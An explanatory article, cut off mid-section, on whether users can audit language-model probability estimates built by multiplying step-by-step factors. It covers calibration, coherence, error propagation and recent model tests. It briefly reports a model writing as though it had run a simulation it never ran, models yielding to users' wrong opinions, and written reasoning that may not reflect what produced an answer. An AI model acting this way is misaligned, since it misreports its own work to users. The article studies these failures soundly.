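# Can users audit and trust the multi-step probability estimates of language models?

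## What a compounded estimate is and what it means to audit one

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are computer programs trained on a great deal of text to predict how text continues, and then trained further to answer questions. People ask these assistants how likely an event is, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a treatment failing. Often the assistant breaks the event into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. The result is a compounded estimate, and the probabilities of the steps are its factors. A direct estimate is a single probability that the assistant gives for the whole event without any steps.

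Suppose a homeowner asks for the chance of a basement flood costing more than $10,000 this winter. The assistant gives these factors (all of them invented for illustration):

- 0.40 that a severe storm hits
- 0.30 that the river overtops its bank, given the storm
- 0.25 that the basement pump fails, given the storm and the flooded bank
- 0.60 that the damage exceeds $10,000, given everything above

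It multiplies them and answers 1.8%.

An answer in this form is easier to check, in some ways, than a bare "about 2%". The homeowner can redo the multiplication, and can dispute the 0.25 if the pump is new. How much more the homeowner can check depends on what the four numbers represent and where they came from.

### The chain rule

The word "given" matters here. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the cases with A in which B happens too. As a formula, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), which rearranges to P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying that step again and again yields the chain rule. With S for the storm, R for the river, F for the pump failure and D for the damage:

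P(S and R and F and D) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(F | S, R) × P(D | S, R, F)

Of 1,000 winters like this one, 400 would have a severe storm, and in 120 of those the river would overtop its bank. The pump would fail in 30 of those 120, and the damage would exceed $10,000 in 18 of those 30. The probability of all four events happening in one winter is therefore 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%.

The chain rule is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent, but each factor must be conditional on everything before it. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that pumps of this type fail in 10% of winters. That rate is the wrong factor to use, because a pump is more likely to fail when the river has reached the garden and the power is out. Using it would lower the answer to 0.7%, even though the multiplication would be correct.

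### Calibration, coherence and faithfulness

One winter's outcome can't show whether the 1.8% estimate is right. The basement would probably stay dry whether the chance of a flood was 1.8% or 6%, and a flood wouldn't refute the estimate, because events with a 1.8% chance sometimes happen.

Scoring therefore requires many estimates. They are calibrated if events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the probability the model states and Z is 1 or 0. In that paper, Z records whether the model's answer to a question was correct, but the definition also applies when Z records whether an event happened, such as a basement flooding. The usual measure of calibration,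 expected calibration error, applies in both cases. To compute it, one sorts the estimates into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of estimates it contains.

Calibrated estimates can still lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the event occurs. If 2% of the houses in a town flood each winter, an assistant that gives every homeowner a 2% estimate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the family by the river. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for confidence that matched its correctness, its calibration error fell, but it became no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

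The Brier score depends on both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. The flood estimate of 1.8% scores 0.018² = 0.0003 if the winter is dry and 0.982² = 0.964 if there is a flood. If the true chance is p and the assistant states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c = p. For rare events, however, a large relative error can change the expected score very little. If the true chance is 1.8% and the assistant says 6%, it has more than tripled the risk, but the expected score rises only from 0.0177 to 0.0194.

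Log-odds make such errors easier to see. The log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and they stretch the scale near 0 and 1. An increase from 1.8% to 6% raises the log-odds from −4.00 to −2.75, a difference of 1.25. The same increase of 4.2 percentage points starting from 50% raises them by only 0.17.

A model's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. Any flood that costs more than $10,000 also costs more than $5,000, so an assistant that gives a 1.8% chance of a loss above $10,000 and a 1% chance of a loss above $5,000 has made a mistake. A user can find this mistake without waiting to see whether a flood happens. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, for example if they are all far too low.

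Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. An assistant could arrive at "about 2%" some other way and then write four reasonable-looking factors that multiply to roughly that number. The homeowner would see the same text as if the assistant had calculated the estimate from those factors.

### Five questions for an audit

With these terms, "can I check this estimate?" splits into five questions.

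1. Is the arithmetic right? Here it is, and anyone can confirm it.
2. Are the factors supported? Someone has to find evidence for the 0.40, the 0.30, the 0.25 and the 0.60, and say how uncertain each of them is, since errors in the factors carry through to the product.
3. Is the structure complete? The chain follows a single route to a flooded basement. A burst pipe is another, and so is a pump that runs all night and cannot keep up. Even with perfect factors, 1.8% is the chance of one route and only a lower limit on the chance the homeowner asked about.
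4. Did the steps produce the figure? This is the question of faithfulness.
5. Do such figures match outcomes? This is the question of calibration, and it takes a record of many estimates.

A user can check only the arithmetic from the answer alone. To judge the support for a factor, a user can apply a standard from Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, which calls a system "lineage-complete" if one can trace every number it reports back to the source records that contributed to it. A 0.30 that a script computed from forty years of river-gauge readings could meet that standard, but a 0.30 that the model simply wrote could not. Vandeventer and colleagues argue that no mechanical procedure can identify the records behind such a number, because the model never computed it from records. Letting the assistant search the web helps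 somewhat by giving the user documents about the river to read, but these still don't amount to a calculation of 0.30.

They also ask for reproducibility, meaning that the same input, settings and software version should give the same output. Assistants generally sample their text with some randomness, so a homeowner who asks twice may get two different sets of factors and have to decide which one to audit.

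All three authors are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper argues for a class of system and describes one example of it, so they have a stake in the conclusion that language models are the wrong tool. The definitions are useful whether or not the reader accepts that conclusion.

Users will find it harder to establish whether the steps produced the figure, partly because the steps on the screen may not be all of the model's reasoning. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that some of its models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer. Users see at most a summary of that text. Even a full transcript would not settle the question. Vandeventer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which written reasoning misrepresented what had driven a model's answer.

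A good result on one question is a poor substitute for a good result on another. Suppose an assistant's flood estimates have matched outcomes for years, but the steps it shows play no part in producing them. The homeowner could reasonably rely on its 1.8% but could not use the steps. If a battery backup would cut the chance of pump failure from 0.25 to 0.05, the steps imply that the flood risk drops to 0.36%, and the homeowner could weigh that reduction against the backup's price. But this calculation is useful only if 0.25 is a sound estimate of pump failure, and a good record for the final figures does not establish that. It is just as possible for the steps to show faithfully how the model got its number and for the number to be badly wrong.

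### What "the underlying model" can mean

People sometimes propose to check an estimate "against the underlying model". The phrase covers three different exercises.

One is comparison with an external model, meaning an explicit statistical or probabilistic model outside the language model. For the flood, this might be a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables (storm, river level, power supply, pump, damage) with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities under every combination of its direct causes. An analyst can compute the flood risk from the tables and compare it with 1.8%. Agreement supports the estimate only to the extent that the tables are accurate. Vandeventer and colleagues go further and propose that the external model do the calculating, while the language model translates the question and writes up the result. Someone else can then rerun the model that produced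 the figure, which isn't possible when an assistant just writes out four factors, because there is no such model.

A user can also compare the estimate with the language model's other answers and decisions. The user can ask for a direct estimate, or for the chance that no such flood happens, and check whether the numbers are consistent. The user can also ask for advice about a bet that costs $5 and pays $100 if the basement floods. The bet breaks even at 5%, so an assistant that puts the chance at 1.8% should advise against it if money is the only consideration. If it recommends the bet, then either the 1.8% or the advice does not reflect whatever estimate it is working from. These checks require no access to the model's internals, but they test only coherence.

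The remaining exercise is to examine the model's internal computation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers with access to those numbers can look for a quantity that behaves like an estimate of flood risk, or alter the numbers and see whether the answer changes. Users of commercial assistants normally cannot do either.

### Why token probabilities are not automatically degrees of belief

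A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are different from the model's estimate of how likely an event is. Suppose the answer reads "1.8%" and the model gave the digit "1" a token probability of 0.35. That 0.35 is the chance of writing "1" at that point, and it doesn't directly measure how likely a flood is.

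A token probability is easier to mistake for a degree of belief when the question is yes-or-no. Suppose the homeowner asks "Will my basement flood?" and "Yes" gets a token probability of 0.10. That number depends partly on how the reply is likely to be phrased, so it can't be read as a 10% degree of belief in a flood. Many sensible replies begin with "It" or "That", and the probability assigned to those words reduces what is left for "Yes", regardless of the flood risk.

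*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a deeper reason. It argues that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who imagines being a head chef, by contrast, has made no error. When a model learns only from text, training adjusts it until its token probabilities match the way text in the data continues, so its internal states are good or bad according to how well they serve that end. The paper allows that the model may contain a representation of the world, but argues that its states are still not beliefs, because a false but simpler representation would be doing its job if it predicted the text better.

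Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to models trained on text alone, not to every assistant. Developers usually train assistants further on human ratings, and if raters reward truthful answers, representing things truthfully can become part of the function of the model's internal states. Such a model could have beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to derive the strength of those beliefs from token probabilities. Inferring belief from token probability is therefore sometimes justified, but it requires an argument about the model's training.

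That argument is still incomplete for the flood estimate. A rater can tell that "Paris" is a better answer than "Lyon" to a question about the capital of France, but not that 1.8% is a better estimate than 6%. To teach this difference, training has to score stated probabilities against results. Wang and colleagues study one such reward, z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier penalty.

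Such training also qualifies a claim by Vandeventer and colleagues that a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The claim fits off-the-shelf models fairly well. In the three small models Wang and colleagues sampled, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below one half, and wrong answers also came with high confidence. But a model can learn from its own record of right and wrong answers if someone trains it to. Training it this way on floods would require a record of floods.

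### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. The company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, the assistant in the example should tell the homeowner if the 0.25 was a guess.

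The October 2025 version went into more detail. OpenAI wanted its assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care where mistakes would be serious. It preferred ordinary phrases such as "I think" to percentages unless someone asked for numbers. It also wanted round figures or ranges for quantities the assistant was unsure of. In one example, "over 100" extinct species was acceptable and "127" was a violation. A homeowner who asks for a chance is asking for a number, but under that guidance "about 2%" would have been better than "1.8%". OpenAI has since retired most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

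Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, while the Spec relies on principles and rules of action. Such documents state a developer's aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. So the homeowner cannot infer from such a document that the assistant was candid about the 0.25.

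## What probability theory says about multiplying estimates

The chain rule is exact, so the multiplication adds no error of its own. If the 1.8% in the flood example is wrong, at least one of the four factors is wrong, or the chain leaves out part of what the homeowner asked about. One can calculate how much each kind of mistake changes the answer.

### Errors in the factors

A relative error in one factor causes the same relative error in the product, whatever the size of the other factors. If the true chance of a severe storm is 1.5 times the assistant's 0.40 and the other factors are correct, the true product is 1.5 times 1.8%, or 2.7%. Errors in several factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If all four true factors are 1.5 times the stated ones, the true risk is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times the stated risk, or 9.1%. If all four stated factors are instead 1.5 times the true ones, the true risk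 is 0.36%.

Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each true factor is either 1.5 times the stated one or the stated one divided by 1.5, with equal chance and regardless of the others. That makes sixteen equally likely combinations:

| Factors the assistant set too low | True risk | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1% | 1 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 4 |
| 0 | 0.36% | 1 |

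In 14 of the 16 combinations, the true risk is between about 0.8% and 4%. On a logarithmic scale, the total error grows with the square root of the number of factors if the errors are independent, and in proportion to the number of factors if they all go in the same direction. In a chain of ten factors, independent errors of this size would typically put the product off by a factor of 3.6, while errors all in the same direction would put it off by a factor of 58.

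The homeowner shouldn't count on the errors to cancel out much, because one model wrote all four numbers. If it tends to understate risks, it will probably understate several of them in the same answer.

An error of a given number of percentage points changes the product most when it is in the smallest factor, so it helps to check that factor first. Raising the pump factor from 0.25 to 0.35 lifts the answer to 2.5%, but raising the damage factor from 0.60 to 0.70 lifts it only to 2.1%.

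The median risk in the table is 1.8%, but the mean is 2.5%, because the high values lie further above 1.8% than the low values lie below it. A decision about one house should use the mean, because if many houses were spread evenly over the sixteen combinations, 2.5% of them would flood. So if the assistant's factors are middle guesses, their product understates the risk. If each factor is already an average over the values it might take, and the errors are independent, then 1.8% is the mean and needs no correction. Assistants rarely explain which kind of factor they have given.

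A direct estimate has errors too, so the chain may still be the better choice. With independent errors like those above, the chain is typically off by a factor of 2.25, which is better than a direct estimate that is typically off by more. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a general expression for this comparison, which gives the random error of a decomposed estimate as a function of the characteristics of its component judgments. But errors can also be systematic. If all four factors are off by 1.5 times in the same direction, the chain is off by a factor of about 5, and a rough direct guess could easily be more accurate.

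### Dependence between the steps

Suppose the assistant's 0.25 is the pump's failure rate over all winters. Severe storms also cut the power, so the right factor might be 0.50, which would double the answer to 3.6%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several things at once. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list flooding among such causes in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. They call the idea that analysts may ignore dependence one of the field's "pernicious myths". The mistake has had serious consequences outside engineering. At the trial of Sally Clark, a witness squared the rate of infant death to get 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) called this calculation invalid because it required the two deaths to be independent.

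If only the separate probabilities a₁ to aₙ are known, and nothing about how the events depend on one another, the chance that all n events happen still has limits:

max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n events) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

The upper limit holds because the events cannot all happen more often than the rarest of them does. The lower limit holds because each event does not happen in a share 1 − aᵢ of winters, and the share of winters in which at least one does not happen can't exceed the sum of those shares.

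If the four numbers in the flood example were all separate rates, these limits would be 0 and 25%. Ferson and colleagues point out that this wide range cannot be narrowed without information about dependence. The limits are more useful when the steps are likely. Four events that each have a probability of 0.9 will all happen between 60% and 90% of the time, compared with 66% if they are independent.

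A user often knows at least the direction of the dependence. Storms make river floods more likely, and both make pump failures more likely. When each event is at least as likely given the earlier ones as it is on its own, the product of the separate rates is the lowest possible probability that all of them happen, and the range for the flood becomes 1.8% to 25%. An assistant that multiplied the separate rates would present the bottom of this range as its best estimate.

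### Shared uncertainty

Factors can also be related because they depend on the same unknown quantity. For example, two factors might be either both 0.1 or both 0.9, with equal chance. Their product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.41. Each factor averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives only 0.25. The average of a product of two quantities equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how they vary together. Here the covariance is 0.16.

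In the flood example, the assistant might not know how violent the storms in the homeowner's area usually are. Suppose the river factor is 0.50 and the pump factor 0.45 in an area with violent storms, and 0.10 and 0.05 in a milder area. If both kinds of area are equally likely, the factors average 0.30 and 0.25, as in the original estimate. Multiplying these averages gives 0.075, but the average of the products is 0.115, so the flood risk is 2.8% instead of 1.8%.

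The chain rule also gives 2.8% if the assistant conditions properly. The river is five times as likely to overtop its bank in a violent area as in a mild one, so once it does, the chance that the area is violent rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the pump factor rises from 0.25 to 0.38. The assistant therefore has to treat each earlier step as evidence about everything else it was unsure of, which is much harder than writing "given the flood" next to a number.

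### Missing and overlapping routes

A chain covers only the cases in which every step happens. The storm, the river flood and the pump failure can each happen or not, which makes eight combinations, and the assistant's chain covers one of them. To find the total risk, one multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance of a large loss in that combination, then adds the eight results.

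If the chance of a large loss is still 0.10 when the pump keeps running, that route adds 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.9%. This can be added to the first route's probability because the pump can't both fail and keep running. If a burst pipe adds another 1%, the total is about 3.7%, twice the assistant's answer. The homeowner can check each step in a chain by asking whether the loss could still happen without it.

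Treating overlapping routes as independent leads to the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If two routes are independent and have chances a and b, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and each further route adds another factor to the product. If the homeowner asks for every way the basement could flood, and the assistant lists ten, each with a 10% chance, the formula gives 65%. With forty routes it gives 98.5%. But many of the items may describe the same event. "The river floods", "the storm drain backs up" and "the power fails during heavy rain" could all describe one bad storm. If all ten always happened together, the true chance would be 10%. The forecasting system in *CHAIN* (2026) reached 0.99999 in one case by combining 39 routes with a formula of this type.

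When events tend to happen together, treating them as independent gives too low a probability that every required step in a chain happens, and too high a probability that at least one of several alternatives happens.

### Nate Silver's six stages

Some writers think people should avoid long chains because they are so prone to these errors. Their standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, and Silver published a figure of 2%. He raised it to about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), and Trump went on to win the nomination.

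When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, discussed the forecast in March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's probabilities implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied 74%. Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the general pattern in which someone lists stages, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number.

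He gave three reasons why the product tends to be too small. People multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages, and even those who know they should condition on them find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if those stages had happened. People also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, though he didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the product towards zero by adding stages.

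A simple example shows how much conditioning could matter here. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance. In August 2015, each stage taken alone would then have had a 50% chance, as on Silver's list, but the chance of passing all six would have been 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11%. After four successes, the chance that Trump was a strong candidate would have risen to 87%, and his chance of passing the last two stages would have been 72%. The inputs are invented and chosen to fit, so they don't establish what Silver should have believed in 2015, but they show that even odds at every stage are compatible with an overall chance seven times as high as 1.6%.

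Silver gave a different explanation in May 2016. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* recounts that he said his early forecasts had relied on "educated guesses" instead of a statistical model, and that there were too few past nominations to justify such a low number. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He also pointed out that one event is a poor test of a probability. Yudkowsky was discussing a forecast that already looked bad.

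### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his factors were already conditional, as a footnote explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics company goes out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found them far less likely than the main one. He denied being a motivated skeptic, saying he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

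Kaufman did agree that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He also acknowledged that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how conditioning could still have gone wrong. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be better at developing ways to revive people. Most of the later risks should then fall, and working this out for some thirty factors would be daunting.

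Kaufman defends the method by pointing to companies that estimate how many people will complete each step toward a purchase. He says these estimates do much better than a guess at the overall rate, though he gives no data. A company can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so each factor is measured and already conditional on the earlier steps. His example therefore supports multiplying measured rates more strongly than multiplying numbers that a person or an assistant estimates without measurements.

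Some evidence also supports judgment-based decomposition. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Assessing conditional probabilities and combining them mathematically produced estimates that were more accurate, and more consistent when repeated, than direct estimates. However, those conditional probabilities involved only a single related event, so the result may not apply to a long chain of required steps.

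A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, defends the equation itself and jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. In the commenter's view, the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly. This is mathematically correct, and Yudkowsky's diagnoses don't contradict it. But his advice never to reason in stages also assumes that people can't avoid these mistakes in practice, and two examples are not enough to establish that.

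A more recent exchange was about this claim. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance that superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill or disempower humanity. He gave a probability of 0.9 that someone builds such AI, 0.3 that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 0.3 that better methods also fail, 0.4 that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and 0.8 that it could then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew of the fallacy and wrote that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones.

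Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that saying so isn't enough. This matters for the two factors of 0.3, because if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than expected, and better methods are then more likely to fail too. Raising the later 0.3 to 0.6 would double the answer to 5.2%, but a reader can't tell from the number whether 0.3 already allows for this. Harms also objected that the stages omit other routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately misusing AI. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, so quoting only the 2.6% leaves out the larger risk.

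### Why long products come out low

Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can by itself make a multiplied estimate far too low. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose true probability is 0.9, split into 24 sub-claims that must all hold. Assigning 0.95 to each and multiplying gives 0.29. To get 0.9, each factor would have to be 0.996, which looks overconfident. According to the dialogue, this suggests that the sub-claims aren't independent. If the first twenty have turned out true, the next one should usually be close to certain.

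But a preference for middling numbers can also raise the product, because it raises factors that should be small. If the four flood factors were correct and the assistant moved each of them halfway towards 0.5, the answer would rise from 1.8% to 3.7%. This preference makes the product too low when the true conditional probabilities are high, as they often are when someone has split one likely event into many small steps.

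The effect also depends on which outcome the chain describes. Harms imagines someone who estimates that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, given that it survived the years before. Multiplying these estimates gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of catastrophe, so the long chain makes safety look unlikely. An assistant could likewise make a dry basement look unlikely to the homeowner by listing everything that has to go right for it to stay dry.

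One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that people make these errors often, and worried more about confident conclusions from oversimplified models. How often the errors happen is an empirical question, but probability theory provides a test for them, because adding detail to a correct chain must leave the product unchanged. Suppose the homeowner asks the assistant to replace "the pump fails" with two steps, and it answers that the power goes out (0.50) and that the backup battery then fails (0.30). The pump factor is now 0.15 instead of 0.25, and the flood risk has dropped from 1.8% to 1.1%, although nothing about the basement has changed. Either one of the probabilities is wrong or the new steps leave out a route, such as a motor that burns out while the power is on. The homeowner can find this inconsistency by asking for the same estimate at two levels of detail.

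## Tests of whether a model's probabilities are correct and fit together

Users can test a model without a record of past floods by asking it for the same estimate at two levels of detail. Researchers have run such tests on many language models and have also given the models probability problems with exact answers. Most of this work dates from 2026.

### Problems with a known answer

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 70 problems. Fifty were standard exercises from a university textbook, and average accuracy on them was 0.96. The other 20 were puzzles on which intuition tends to mislead people. Many of these needed only elementary probability, but average accuracy fell to 0.59, and the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, reached 0.84.

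One puzzle disguises the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without a car, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the disguised version, one door hides a car and two hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, and it is not the one the contestant wants.

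If the contestant picked the right sheep, the host had to show the wrong one. If the contestant picked the car, the host had a one-half chance of showing the wrong sheep. The contestant can't have picked the wrong sheep, because the host has shown it. The chance that the right sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is correct only for the usual version.

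Disguising well-known paradoxes lowered models' accuracy by more than 20% on average. The set of paradoxes was small, and some of the stronger models still recognized the originals. But the result is a reason to be careful when an assistant's steps look like a textbook solution, because the homeowner's basement may differ from the textbook case in a way that changes the answer.

Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to the prompt as if it were the user's own opinion. This cut accuracy by 11% when the wrong answer stood alone, by 7% when it came with a faulty argument the researchers had written, and by 34% when it came with a faulty argument one of the models had produced. A homeowner who pastes one assistant's estimate into another for a second opinion therefore shouldn't treat agreement as independent confirmation.

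Another set of problems concerns learning from evidence, which matters for compounded estimates because each factor has to reflect whatever the earlier steps would reveal. The correct method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on this rule with ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about fictional proteins. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability and the distribution of its measurements.

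In one example, four proteins were equally likely before a measurement of −1.47. The probability density of that value was 0.354 for one protein, 0.012 for another and practically zero for the other two. The leading protein's probability was therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on. Without reasoning, it picked the right protein but gave the runner-up a probability of 0.357 instead of 0.033, which would be a tenfold error in a risk estimate.

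Reasoning models did nearly as well across the simpler puzzles, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic slips. The harder puzzles need a computer simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it correctly identified this need, wrote as though it had run a simulation, and gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run code, it answered 0.266. Gemma didn't invent a simulation in the same situation, so not every model does this, but a user told that an assistant "simulated" a risk should ask to see the program and its output.

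Filbry and colleagues also had models play 20 Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. They had no outside answer key, so they compared each model's probabilities for the animals with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgments of how each animal fits each question. The two diverged after a few questions with reasoning off, but Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions with reasoning on. An earlier paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), measured token probabilities in models of up to about 14 billion parameters that were not trained as assistants. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence.

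The ProteinWorld prompt contains every distribution the model needs, so these results are encouraging about the calculation but less informative about the homeowner's flood question, which provides no distributions.

### Checks that need no answer key

When nobody knows the right answer, a researcher can still ask several related questions and see whether the answers agree. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, took this approach from psychology. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about pairs of events, such as cold and rain on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, for example:

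P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' sums differed from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. The difference was larger when a sum had more added terms than subtracted ones. One explanation is that the forecaster starts with coherent probabilities but each answer is shifted towards one half. If the shift turns a probability p into 0.8p + 0.1, the sum above comes to 0.1 instead of 0, because two of the extra 0.1s are added and only one is subtracted. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, though none of the models was perfectly coherent.

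A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but answers can pass and still be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of assigning a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which add up to 1 but should both be 0.5.

Filbry and colleagues ran such checks on real forecasting questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro related questions in separate chats. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas region at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, but an 88% chance that it would not. Its estimate for at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan rose from 3% to 10% when the researchers described this as a death toll in "four figures".

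When the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, almost every model failed more than half of the checks of each type. They counted even tiny discrepancies as failures, and one of their pairs treats a court "blocking" a rule as the same event as "striking it down", although a court can block a rule temporarily. These choices are still unlikely to explain so many failures. In a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini failed 10% of the checks and Gemma failed only one of 30.

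So the models can apply the rules when they have the related numbers. A consistency check therefore works best for the homeowner in a new chat. In the same chat, the assistant can make its second answer fit the first, so the homeowner learns little about either answer from their agreement.

### The law of total probability

The checks so far compare two or three simple statements. In a compounded estimate, the probabilities of the intermediate steps must fit the probability of the whole, which is a harder requirement.

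Suppose the storm has come and the river has flooded. The pump then either fails or keeps running. With the figures used earlier, the chance of a large loss is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225. If the homeowner asks directly for the chance of a large loss after such a storm and flood, a coherent assistant must also answer 0.225. This is the law of total probability. For an event X and a set of possibilities z, exactly one of which is true:

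P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models obey this law when they have to work out z for themselves. The question is of interest because of Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organization LawZero, which would be trained with a penalty for violations of this kind. The seven models had no such training.

One test item is about a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. In the prompt, careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, 65% of sources are careful, and claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. The prompt also gives the track records of three sources. Two, including the Vigoum Gazette, report that the plant will stay open, and one reports that it will close. The prompt does not specify whether the Gazette is careful.

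The correct probabilities are:

- 0.258 that the Gazette is careful, and 0.742 that it is careless
- 0.114 that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful
- 0.374 that the plant closes if the Gazette is careless

The Gazette has reported that the plant will stay open, so closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful. The law of total probability gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct answer when the question is simply how likely the plant is to close.

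Potash put each of these five questions to the model in a separate call, consisting of one question and one answer. The model therefore never saw its other answers and couldn't adjust one to match the rest. Combining the four component answers gives the model's own decomposition, D. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and D in log-odds:

r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of D

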